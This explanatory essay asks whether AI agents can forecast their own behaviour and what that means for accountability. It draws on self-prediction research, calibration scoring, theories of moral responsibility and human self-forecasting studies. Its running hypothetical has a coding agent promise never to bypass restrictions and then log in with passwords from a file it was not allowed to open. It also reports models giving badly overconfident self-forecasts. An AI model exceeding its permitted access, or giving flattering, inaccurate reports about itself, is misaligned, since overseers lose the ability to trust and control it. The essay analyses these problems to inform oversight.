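# Can AI systems forecast their own behaviour, and what that means for accountability

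## What a self-forecast is and how its accuracy is measured

A self-forecast is a system's advance statement about what it will do, how likely it is to do it, or how likely it is to succeed. People often make such statements about themselves, and much everyday trust and blame depends on them, because holding someone responsible for an act usually assumes that the person could have anticipated it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce self-forecasts when users ask for them. The accuracy of these forecasts affects how far people can rely on them when supervising AI systems, accepting commitments from those systems, or deciding who is responsible for harm.

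Suppose a software engineer wants an AI coding agent, a program that reads and edits files and runs commands on its own, to repair a login service. She first asks it whether it will finish the repair and whether it would ever bypass a restriction, such as by using a password from a file it had no permission to open. The agent replies that it is about 70% likely to finish and that it would never bypass a restriction. She wants to know how far she can trust these answers. She could instead use an outside forecast, a prediction that someone makes without asking the system, for example from its record on similar jobs.

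### What a system can forecast about itself

The most immediate thing a system can forecast is its own next words. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models whether their output to a given prompt would be an odd or an even number, or what its second character would be. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked for the k-th word of a reply, with k from one to ten. Both teams barred the models from reasoning in writing first, because a model could otherwise write out the reply and copy the answer from it. Researchers can easily check these forecasts by running the prompt and comparing the output with the prediction.

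A system may also have to forecast its choice in a described situation. Naphade and colleagues gave models ethical dilemmas with two possible actions. They had each model reason through a dilemma ten times, averaged the probabilities it finally gave the two actions, and compared that average with the model's prediction without reasoning. The model therefore had to predict the outcome of a long deliberation it had not yet carried out.

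A model can also forecast how often it will behave a certain way across many situations, and no single run can confirm or refute such a rate. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured, among other things, how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when the user pushes back, separately for each academic subject, and asked the model to predict those rates.

Success at a task is different again, because it depends on the task as well as the system. A system could predict its own habits perfectly and still misjudge how hard a bug is to fix. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it.

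The engineer's question about finishing the repair concerns success. Her question about restrictions includes the word "ever", so it concerns a rate rather than a single choice. Answering "no" makes the strong claim that the rate is zero or very close to it. If an agent bypasses a restriction in 1% of jobs, and the jobs are independent, the chance of at least one bypass in a hundred jobs is 63%. Checking the claim also takes many test jobs, because an agent with a true rate of 1% would still get through 300 jobs without a bypass about one time in twenty.

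### Why the same system behaves differently

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Picking the token is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often the model picks something other than the most likely token. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that at a temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce programs that differ only in a variable name, or programs that use different algorithms.

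Runs still vary at a temperature of zero, which in theory removes the variation, because rounding and the way servers batch requests introduce small differences. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at 500 real software issues and found that repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of tokens. One of their agents solved 34.4% of the issues on an average single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. So for more than a third of the issues, five attempts gave a mixture of success and failure. The best possible forecast for those issues is a probability, because a yes or no could not be reliable.

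Behaviour also depends on context, meaning all the text the model is working from. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) inserted a short misleading statement into a school-level mathematics problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had correctly answered 623 before the insertion, but it answered 622 in nine out of ten trials afterwards. In a separate query, the model was shown the edit and asked whether its answer would change, and it said no. The engineer's question also puts the agent in a different context from the one it is forecasting. The agent answers in a short chat with no files open, whereas any bypass would come much later, after a long run of commands and error messages.

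Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, which changes the model's parameters and so its behaviour. Developers use it to shape assistants, and researchers have used it to train models to predict their own behaviour. But Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so its predictions partly described the model as it was before tuning.

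Finally, the engineer is dealing with an agent, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and runs the loop of action and observation. The harness can greatly affect how the agent behaves. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, built blocked tasks, which no agent could properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. They measured how often an agent identified the obstacle and stopped for the right reason. When they changed the harness but kept the model fixed, that rate rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. However, they had selected the harness on those same tasks, and in a parallel retail experiment the selected harness did no better than the original on new blocked tasks. Still, the result makes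 it unclear whether "you" in "will you finish?" means the model or the whole agent. The model produces the forecast, but the behaviour also depends on the harness, about which the model may have little information.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

One failure after a forecast of 70% does not show whether the forecast was accurate, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. Accuracy has to be measured over a set of forecasts, and it has two parts. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the tasks given a 70% chance of success should succeed. Discrimination is how well the forecasts give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

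Suppose the engineer gives the agent five tasks and writes down its forecast before each.

| Task | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | success (1) | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.90 | failure (0) | 0.8100 |
| C | 0.85 | success (1) | 0.0225 |
| D | 0.80 | failure (0) | 0.6400 |
| E | 0.70 | failure (0) | 0.4900 |

Overconfidence is the mean forecast minus the success rate. The forecasts average 0.84 and the agent succeeded on two tasks out of five, so its overconfidence is 0.84 − 0.40 = 0.44.

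The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. A perfect score is 0. The squared errors in the table add up to 1.965, and dividing by five gives the agent a score of 0.393. A forecaster who knew nothing could say 50% every time and score 0.25, which is better than the agent's score.

The result is different for discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest form of AUROC as the share of pairs, each made of one success and one failure, in which the success had the higher forecast. Here, tasks A and C succeeded and tasks B, D and E failed, which makes six pairs. A had a higher forecast than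 B, D and E, while C had a higher forecast than D and E but a lower one than B. The success therefore had the higher forecast in five of the six pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

So the agent ranks its tasks well but is badly overconfident. If the engineer subtracts 0.44 from every forecast, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, while the Brier score falls from 0.393 to about 0.199. She can make this correction only because she kept a record. Someone using the agent for the first time would not know how much to subtract from a forecast of 95%. Poor ranking is harder to fix. A forecaster that gave 40% for all five tasks would have zero overconfidence and a Brier score of 0.24, but its AUROC would be 0.5, with ties counted as half, and its forecasts would not help anyone decide which tasks to hand over.

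Many studies also report expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sort forecasts into bins of similar confidence, find the absolute gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. With one bin for forecasts of 0.90 and above and another for the rest, the gaps here are 0.425 and 0.45, and the weighted average is 0.44. This equals the overconfidence because the forecasts are too high on average in both bins. The two measures differ when a forecaster is overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, since those errors cancel in the overconfidence figure.

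Both patterns occur in real systems. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most ranked tasks better than chance. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a worse case, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Before starting a set of software tasks, it put its chance of success at 99% on average, but it solved only 22% of them. Because nearly all its forecasts were at the top of the scale, they barely ranked the tasks, and its AUROC was 0.53. Small samples make such results uncertain. On the same 100 tasks, another model had an AUROC of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.75, which would be quite useful.

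Forecasts of rates need slightly different measures. Blandfort and Pawar use the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions as the counterpart to discrimination, and the average signed error as the counterpart to overconfidence. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every subject. Blandfort and Pawar score this as zero correlation because a constant prediction doesn't rank the subjects.

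High raw accuracy can also mislead. Zeng and colleagues point out that if an edit to the prompt changes a model's answer in only 5% of cases, a model that always predicts "no change" will be right 95% of the time. They therefore measure how far a model beats a dummy predictor, a simple rule that uses only the overall frequencies. A model's claim that "I would never bypass a restriction" should be tested the same way. If bypasses are rare, the claim will nearly always look correct but give no information about when they happen.

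### Why a correct forecast need not come from introspection

Accurate forecasts do not show that an agent arrived at them by introspection. Introspection is learning about oneself from one's own internal states rather than from training text or from watching one's own behaviour. It matters here because it may give a system privileged access, which is information about itself that it can use but an equally able outside observer with the same evidence cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as the everyday example. A person knows that she is hungry without studying her own face, while everyone else has to rely on her expression or what she tells them.

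A self-report can be correct without privileged access. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping subject's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She correctly says that she has a fever, but anyone else in the room could have said so too. The same team asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. When the prompt asked for a crazy sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", whatever the real setting was. They judged their own temperature no better than other models could.

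A coding agent can base its forecasts on many sources of information that are also available to others. Its training text is likely to include descriptions of AI assistants and the sort of bug they tend to fix. Kaddour and colleagues open with an agent that estimated a 72% chance of repairing an authentication error, because the issue was well defined, the error message pointed to the problem and the fix followed existing patterns in the code. The repair failed, and any competent programmer could have found the same reasons in the repository. "I would never bypass a restriction" may likewise describe how AI assistants are supposed to behave, and Blandfort and Pawar found that models' self-descriptions are mostly generic in this way. One check is to ask the generic-agent question, which replaces "you" with capable AI agents in general. Another is to look for an own-model advantage, which is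 how much better a model predicts its own behaviour than another model predicts it.

For an engineer making an immediate decision about an agent, an accurate forecast is equally useful whether it comes from introspection or from general knowledge of AI assistants. The source starts to matter when the agent is unusual, for example because a small firm fine-tuned it on its own code, since general knowledge won't cover what makes that agent different.

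Researchers disagree about what introspection requires. For Binder and colleagues, a model introspects when it reports a fact about itself that nobody could derive from its training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects this definition as too weak because it includes facts a model could infer by reading its own outputs. The paper requires access to internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that even privileged access to those states is not enough. They note that a model uses its internal states when it labels a film review as positive, but nobody considers that introspection. In their view, the model must also represent those states as its own.

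Under any of these definitions, forecasting takes more than introspection. As philosophers use the term, introspection reaches only current or very recent states of mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010). A voter cannot know by introspection alone that she will be depressed if her candidate loses in November. Similarly, even an agent with perfect access to its state when questioned would have to infer from that state what it will do hours later, in a context it has not yet seen.

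### Responsibility, accountability and liability

The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* describes responsibility, accountability and liability as "closely related yet different". Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame for an act. Accountability means having to explain an act and bear its consequences under some rule or institution, and liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty. Suppose the engineer's agent deletes a client's customer records. If she ignored a warning that it might, she may deserve blame. Her head of department, who knew nothing of the warning, may still have to explain the loss to the client and change how the team works. The company may owe the client money under its contract even if nobody there did anything blameworthy. A self-forecast could affect all three differently, and would bear most directly on blame, which many philosophers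 tie to what the person blamed could foresee.

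## Whether responsibility requires an agent to foresee its own acts

Suppose the engineer's coding agent, after replying that it would never bypass a restriction, later opens the password file and logs in with what it finds. If the agent could not have predicted this about itself, someone might argue that it cannot be responsible for it either. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent is responsible for an act only if it was aware, or could have been aware, of what it was doing.
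2. An agent can be aware of what it is doing only if it could have predicted beforehand that it would do it.
3. Agents of a certain kind often cannot predict their own acts.
4. So agents of that kind are often not responsible for their acts.

None of these steps is specific to software, so anyone who accepts the argument for language models has to accept it for people too, if people also forecast their own behaviour poorly. Psychologists have found that people do this badly enough to cast doubt on the argument, since almost everyone still holds people responsible for their actions.

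### What an agent has to be aware of

Most philosophers accept some version of step 1. They usually hold that a person is open to praise or blame only if she meets a control condition, which concerns whether she acted freely enough, and an epistemic condition, which concerns what she was aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the epistemic condition with the case of John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks her arm. Whether John is to blame seems to depend on whether he was aware that he was starting the treadmill with Mary on it, that this was wrong or would hurt her, that an injury might follow, and that he could have left the button alone.

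Of these, only the possible injury lies in the future, and there John needs a conditional belief that someone may get hurt if he presses the button. He could hold that belief for an hour without any idea whether he will press it. He could also press it on an impulse he would never have predicted, and still know exactly what he is doing as he does it. So step 2 does not follow from step 1, because the epistemic condition is mainly about foreseeing what an act would lead to, which is different from foreseeing that one will perform it.

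Even the belief about consequences need not be a well-founded forecast. The philosopher Gideon Rosen describes Dorfman, who buys what he believes is arsenic from a notorious liar and puts it in his wife's tea. It is arsenic, and she dies. Dorfman did not know this, because he had no good reason to trust the seller, but his true belief seems enough to make him fully blameworthy. Some philosophers require the belief to be justified, while others do not require it to be true.

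Many also hold that someone can be responsible for an outcome without actually foreseeing it. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that responsibility depends on whether the person could reasonably have foreseen the outcome. A person who throws a rock at someone's head cannot escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. But if a villain had secretly built a machine that kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, you would not be to blame for breathing at that rate.

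The requirement that John believe he had an alternative may even count against step 2. If he had been certain an hour earlier that he would press the button, he might have found it hard to see not pressing it as a real option. Some philosophers hold that people cannot predict whether they will do something while they are still deciding whether to do it. Carolina Sartorio denies that blame requires a belief in alternatives. She argues that people can be blameworthy even if they know they could not have done otherwise, as long as this knowledge plays no part in their deliberation.

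Computer scientists have drawn the same line between consequences and acts in a formal model. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, define when one software agent among several is responsible for an outcome. Each agent has a plan, which is a fixed list of actions, and a set S of starting situations that it cannot tell apart. An agent is causally responsible if its actions contributed to the outcome in the right way. It has what they call agentive responsibility only if it also knew that its actions would, or in some cases could, do so. In the most demanding version, an agent following plan π is responsible for an outcome ω if two things hold:

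- as long as the agent follows π, ω happens from every starting situation in S and whatever the other agents do;
- from the actual starting situation, some combination of plans for all the agents would have avoided ω.

In a weaker sense, an agent is passively responsible for an outcome ω if ω happened and the agent could have prevented it by acting differently while the other agents acted as they did. Suppose a self-driving car reaches a junction without knowing whether a second car has already crossed. If both cars move at once, they collide, and the first is passively responsible because it could have waited. Before it moves, the first car can check every plan open to it for this kind of responsibility. It can calculate that "go now" might make it responsible for a collision and that "stay put" could not.

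The car never has to predict which plan it will follow, because Parker and colleagues consider an agent that has already decided on its own actions and is uncertain only about the starting situation and the other agents. They regard agentive responsibility as necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. They would have preferred to count only outcomes that were reasonably likely, but their model has no probabilities, so any possible outcome counts. The model also assumes that every agent carries out its plan, and this simplification matters more here. A coding agent that chooses each command after reading the output of the last one may depart from the plan it announced, so it is also uncertain about its own later behaviour.

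### When the consequence is one's own later act

People face this uncertainty whenever an earlier choice affects how they will act later. A driver who drinks all evening and hits a cyclist on the way home may by then be too drunk to steer properly or even notice the cyclist. Philosophers usually explain her blame by tracing. They look for an earlier time when she met both conditions, such as when she ordered a third drink knowing that her car was outside, and derive her responsibility for the crash from that choice. This works only if she could reasonably have foreseen at the bar that someone might get hurt. Step 2 is partly right about such cases, because the drink could lead to the injury only through her driving, so she had to be able to foresee something about her own behaviour.

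Manuel Vargas argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that when people make a choice, they often cannot foresee the later act it leads to. In his best-known example, a teenager named Jeff deliberately turns himself into a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular. Many years later, as a manager, he lays off his staff callously without noticing that he is being callous. Most people would blame Jeff, but it is hard to believe that he could have foreseen this as a teenager. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Vargas asks for too much detail, since a boy who sets out to become a jerk can foresee that he will treat some people badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same disagreement with another example, in which one side requires John to have believed that Mary might break her arm, and the other requires only that he believed someone might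 be harmed. The disagreement matters a lot for self-forecasts, because few people could predict a particular outburst next March, but many know that they lose their temper when they are tired.

Tracing can also lead back indefinitely. Suppose John thought that the button was a light switch. He is then to blame only if he is to blame for that mistake, perhaps because he ignored a warning sign. But if blame for ignoring the sign requires that he was aware of what he was doing, and he wasn't, we have to look for a still earlier failure. Michael Zimmerman and Rosen conclude that tracing can stop only at an act that someone performed while consciously believing that it was wrong, all things considered. Such acts are probably rare, so most everyday blame for ignorant wrongdoing would be a mistake. Most philosophers take this result as evidence that the argument requires too much awareness. Step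 2 would require even more, because a forecast must also have been possible.

Two replies to Zimmerman and Rosen are especially relevant to self-forecasts. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless argue that if someone knows that what she is doing might make her forget something important, she can be responsible for what she does after forgetting it, even though she never decided to do wrong. On this view, she needs only a rough idea of her own unreliability to be responsible. William FitzPatrick argues that a person can be to blame for ignorance that comes from vices such as overconfidence, laziness or dismissiveness, even if she does not recognise them as vices. A flattering self-forecast might then be a reason for blame. Neil Levy objects that it is unreasonable to expect someone to correct a fault that she sees no reason to correct.

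### Accounts of blame that need no foresight

Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) analyses the control condition for responsibility in terms of reasons-responsiveness rather than foresight. The act must come from a process in the agent that recognises reasons in a regular, understandable way and would react to at least some strong reason to act differently. A shoplifter who would have put the goods back if a guard had been watching meets this test, but someone with a compulsion that nothing would have stopped does not. The process must also be the agent's own, which requires her to see herself as someone whose choices affect the world and whom others can fairly praise or blame. This self-knowledge does not include predicting particular acts. An observer could also test reasons-responsiveness without asking the agent, by changing the reasons and seeing whether the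 behaviour changes.

T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith connect responsibility to an agent's judgments. Scanlon holds that blaming someone means responding to what her act shows about her attitudes towards other people. Smith's paper *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005) uses the example of forgetting a close friend's birthday. Nobody chooses to forget, and few people could say in advance that they will, but the friend may reasonably be hurt because what people remember partly reflects what they think is important. On this account, someone who sincerely predicts that she would never lie to a colleague, and then does, is no less answerable for whatever the lie shows about her judgment. Critics reply that lapses are weak evidence, since a devoted friend can forget a birthday in a bad week, and then it is unclear which judgment she would be answering for.

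George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009) is about negligence, in which someone causes harm without realising it at the time. On a very hot day, a mother named Alessandra leaves the family dog in the car while she picks up her children from school. The pickup usually takes a few minutes, but she gets drawn into a long dispute with the school and forgets about the dog, which she later finds unconscious. She did not foresee that she would forget, and her lapse can't be traced to an earlier choice, since leaving the dog for a few minutes had always been safe. Sher argues that she can still be responsible if her failure to realise what was happening falls below a standard that applied to her, given the evidence she had, and comes from the attitudes and traits that make her the person she is. His opponents answer that she never had a moment at which she could knowingly have done better, and that blaming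 her for how her mind works comes close to blaming her for bad luck.

David Shoemaker suggests that such disagreements arise partly because "responsible" covers three different things, which he distinguishes in *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015):

- Attributability: an act expresses the agent's character, meaning what she cares about and is committed to. It can make admiration or disdain appropriate.
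- Answerability: an act reflects the agent's judgment about which reasons were better, so others can ask her why she did this instead of something else. The typical responses are pride and regret.
- Accountability: an act shows how much regard the agent has for other people, and she is capable of such regard. The typical responses are gratitude and anger.

Shoemaker's "accountability" is therefore about deserving anger or gratitude, not reporting to an institution. He uses cases such as psychopathy and dementia to argue that a person may be responsible in one of these ways but not another. Smith's forgetful friend is mainly a case of answerability. None of the three kinds of responsibility requires the agent to have predicted the act. Answerability does require a kind of self-report, an account of the agent's reasons, but the agent can give it afterwards.

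### How well people forecast themselves

These accounts give theoretical reasons to doubt step 2. The research on people also tests the argument, by showing whether step 3 is true of agents whom nearly everyone regards as responsible.

Earlier research had shown that people think they are more likely than their peers to act generously. That can't be true of most people, but it leaves open whether they think too well of themselves or too badly of others. To find out, Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, compared students' predictions about themselves and their peers with what people did. One study asked about buying a daffodil during a charity drive for the American Cancer Society. Another used a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. *The paradox of knowing*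 (Dunning, 2013) summarises these results and later ones, including a study by Dunning and Emily Balcetis on whether students would help a research assistant who had spilled a box of jigsaw pieces.

| Behaviour | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
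| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Helping with the puzzle, when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Helping with the puzzle, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

People's predictions about themselves were too high by 23 to 67 percentage points. They also expected to help just as often in a group as alone, although the presence of others cut the actual rate by 27 points. They expected a drop of 22 points for other people, which was nearly right. In the puzzle study, however, their predictions for others were also more than 20 points too high both times. Epley and Dunning traced part of the difference in accuracy to base rates (how often people in general do something), which participants used readily when predicting others but were reluctant to apply to themselves.

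People with a strong bias like this could still be good at discrimination, for example if those who say they will vote are much more likely to vote than those who say they won't. In one of the voting studies, students' own predictions correlated at 0.51 with whether they voted, only slightly higher than the 0.48 for predictions by a peer who had received only five pieces of information about the student. Dunning does find that people have an advantage in judging their own private states, such as doubt and anxiety, which others cannot easily see.

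The size of the bias also depends on culture. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) compared people from individualist cultures with people from collectivist ones, which place more weight on social roles and group harmony. In one study, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give to other children, and a week later had the chance to give some. Children from countries such as Spain gave, on average, as many as they had predicted, while children from countries such as Britain gave far fewer.

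People are also too optimistic about when they will finish things. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but those who finished within the study period took 55.5 days on average. Fewer than 30% met their best estimate, and fewer than half met even the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. The estimates still correlated at 0.77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer generally did. Like those of the engineer's agent in the worked example, the students' estimates were in roughly the right order but badly overconfident.

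In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while they predicted when they would finish a piece of coursework. Of the thoughts they expressed, 74% were about how the work would go and only 7% were about past projects. In a fourth experiment, the researchers therefore tried to make students use their past experience to predict when they would finish an hour-long computer exercise. The computer recorded when each student completed it. Recalling how previous assignments had gone hardly helped, and students still finished a day later than they predicted. Another group also had to write a realistic story in which they finished the exercise as close to the deadline as they usually did. Their predictions were right on average, and 60% finished on time, compared with 29% of students who had received no such help. But the typical error was still just under two days, because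 some students were now too pessimistic. Writing the story removed the bias without giving students a better idea of which tasks would take longest.

Outside forecasts were not necessarily more accurate either. Other students who predicted when these students would finish paid much more attention to past delays. Their predictions were 1.7 days too pessimistic on average, while the students' own were 1.3 days too optimistic. Later studies have repeated the main finding, and *Backward planning* reviews examples of people underestimating how long personal, academic and work tasks would take.

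The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience are probably the most famous case of failed prediction. He told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts, whenever that person made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor. Milgram first described the experiment to 14 Yale students and asked them how 100 Americans would behave (*Behavioral Study of Obedience*, 1963). On average they expected 1.2% to reach 450 volts, and no student expected more than 3%. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65%) reached 450 volts, and none stopped before 300. Psychiatrists did little better, expecting only 4% to reach 300 volts, according to Milgram's later account for general readers, *The Perils of Obedience*. Blass (1999) reviewed the evidence that people who have not heard of the result fail to predict it.

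These predictions were about other people, so they do not directly measure self-forecasting. They show the limits of the base rates that helped Dunning's students predict so accurately. People know roughly how often others vote or give to charity because they have seen it many times, but those asked to predict Milgram's results had no experience of a situation like his experiment.

### Recognising an act and guarding against it

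People therefore often mispredict their own acts, usually in a flattering direction, at least when it comes to generosity and deadlines. Someone could defend step 2 by saying it requires only that a person *could* have predicted the act. The students who expected to buy daffodils could have predicted much better by assuming they were like everyone else. But this defence fails for Milgram's volunteers, who had no useful base rate to apply to themselves because almost nobody foresaw how people would behave in his experiment.

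The volunteers nevertheless knew what they were doing while they did it. They believed the shocks were real, and when Milgram asked how painful the last few had been, their ratings averaged 13.4 on a 14-point scale. Many sweated, trembled and groaned. Someone who wants to excuse the men who went to 450 volts will probably cite the experimenter's pressure, which is a matter of control. It would be strange to excuse them because they had not predicted that morning that they would obey. The case counts strongly against step 2, because the volunteers were aware of their acts but had no realistic chance of forecasting them.

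A defender of the original premise can give up step 2 and still hold that responsibility requires the ability to notice and correct an act, or an earlier opportunity to guard against it. People can recognise what they are doing partway through and stop, as 14 of Milgram's 40 volunteers did. They can also learn where they are weak and take precautions, such as leaving the car at home before a party. An accurate self-forecast is one way to find out when precautions are necessary, but a person can also learn this from her record or a friend's warning.

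This is the best reply available, though the same experiments show its limits. The 26 men who continued had noticed that something was wrong, so noticing is not enough without the ability to act on it. People also turn down precautions because they misjudge themselves. Dunning describes a study of a service that gave people savings tips and monitored their spending. Participants thought it would make almost no difference to whether they stayed within their budgets, but those assigned to it were about 11% more likely to stay within them.

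Rules set by other people can partly make up for an agent's poor predictions of its own behaviour. In one experiment by Buehler and colleagues, 62 students had coursework with an external deadline. Only 39% finished by the time they had predicted, but 81% met the deadline. Their teachers could count on most of them to hand in the work without using their forecasts.

The next questions about the engineer's agent are whether it can recognise a bypass as it begins one, whether it would then stop, and who can take precautions beforehand. If it starts each job with no memory of earlier ones, it can learn its weaknesses from experience only if someone gives it a record of those jobs. The engineer can keep that record and restrict the agent's access to the password file. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a person in her position has to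 answer for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions before it acted.

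## Limits on what a deciding agent can predict about itself

People predict their own behaviour badly partly because they think too well of themselves and ignore how they have acted before. An agent could in principle avoid both mistakes. But some philosophers and computer scientists argue that even an unbiased agent with complete information about itself could not always say in advance what it would do. If they are right, better training cannot eliminate every failure to predict oneself. How much this matters to engineers depends on which predictions the arguments rule out.

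### An agent that defies its own forecast

In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes a device with a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light at noon. At 11:59 a predictor must press a red or a blue button to record which bulb it expects to light. A sensor detects which button it pressed, and the device lights the other bulb. The predictor will be wrong even if it knows every law of physics and the device's whole design.

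Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, set out the general construction:

1. A predictor announces a number P, either 0 or 1, which is supposed to match an action A that an agent will take later. A correct forecast therefore requires P = A.
2. The agent learns P before it acts.
3. The agent always does the opposite of what it reads, so A = not-P.
4. A correct forecast would therefore require P = not-P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

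The predictor and the agent can be the same system. Suppose the engineer's agent must write down whether it will patch an old software library (0) or replace it (1), and its instructions are to do the opposite of what it wrote. Either prediction will be wrong. A few lines of code would be enough to make an agent behave this way, so no free will or randomness is needed.

The agent's behaviour can still be predicted. If the predictor always announces 0 when it finds no solution, the agent will do 1, and everyone, including the predictor, can work this out. But the predictor cannot correctly announce 1, because the agent would then do 0. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that the difficulty arises because the announcement itself affects what happens next.

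Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine cannot hold a complete and current description of itself, since the description would have to include the act of describing. He also used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer certain mathematical questions about its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better machine could return an error message to such questions, and that this response would be easy to predict. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1959), MacKay imagined a scientist who describes the state of the part of your brain that will take in the description. If you believed the description, your brain would change and the description would be out of date. MacKay developed this argument in a 1960 paper on free choice.

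In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) considered a deliberately contrary agent and argued that keeping the forecast secret might not help the predictor. An agent with the same information as the predictor, and enough time to use it, can work out the forecast and then do something else. It will do so only if it cares more about being unpredictable than about the difference between its best and worst options. A poker player deciding whether to bluff might meet that condition.

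Most agents are usually not disposed to defy a forecast of their own behaviour. A coding agent that predicts it will patch a library normally has no reason to replace the library just because of that prediction. Rummens and Cuypers also describe the opposite extreme, a "fatalist" agent that does whatever is forecast, so that every announced forecast comes true. And an engineer can easily keep a forecast from a language model by asking for it in one session and running the job in another. The model in the second session could still make its own forecast, probably a similar one, but that would make the forecast fail only if the model were also disposed to defy it.

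### Predicting a choice while making it

A different argument applies even to agents that are not contrary. Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued in 1958 that if someone is already certain, from evidence, what she will do, she has nothing left to decide. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn went further and held that someone deliberating should not even assign probabilities to her options.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, supports this with an argument about betting. Suppose a woman choosing between jobs in Leeds and York prefers Leeds, and someone offers her a ticket that pays £100 if she takes the Leeds job. She should be willing to pay almost £100 for it, because she can buy the ticket, take the job and collect the money. If the price she will pay measures how likely she thinks the outcome is, she must be certain that she will choose Leeds. But then York is not a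 real possibility for her, and she has no choice to make. The same reasoning applies whenever she prefers one option, so principles of rational choice would never have anything to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that a deliberator should assign probabilities to her own choices.

He concedes that she could assign probabilities to her own choices without contradicting herself, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" for deliberation. Spohn agrees that they are useless. To choose well, she needs to know what would follow if she took each job, and the probability that she will take it does not help.

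Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that willingness to both buy the ticket and take the job is different from willingness to buy the ticket on its own. If the agent has any doubt that she will go through with the move, she may refuse to pay the full £100 for a ticket that can at best return her money. Levi answers that his example leaves no room for this doubt, because buying the ticket and taking the job is a single option under her control. If she lacks that control, she is predicting what she will do rather than deliberating about it.

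*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) names James Joyce and Alan Hájek among those who think that deliberators can assign probabilities to their own choices. Joyce argues that a person's belief about what she will decide tends to come true because it helps cause the act. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the main arguments for Levi's view, including the one about betting, and suggests several uses for the probabilities.

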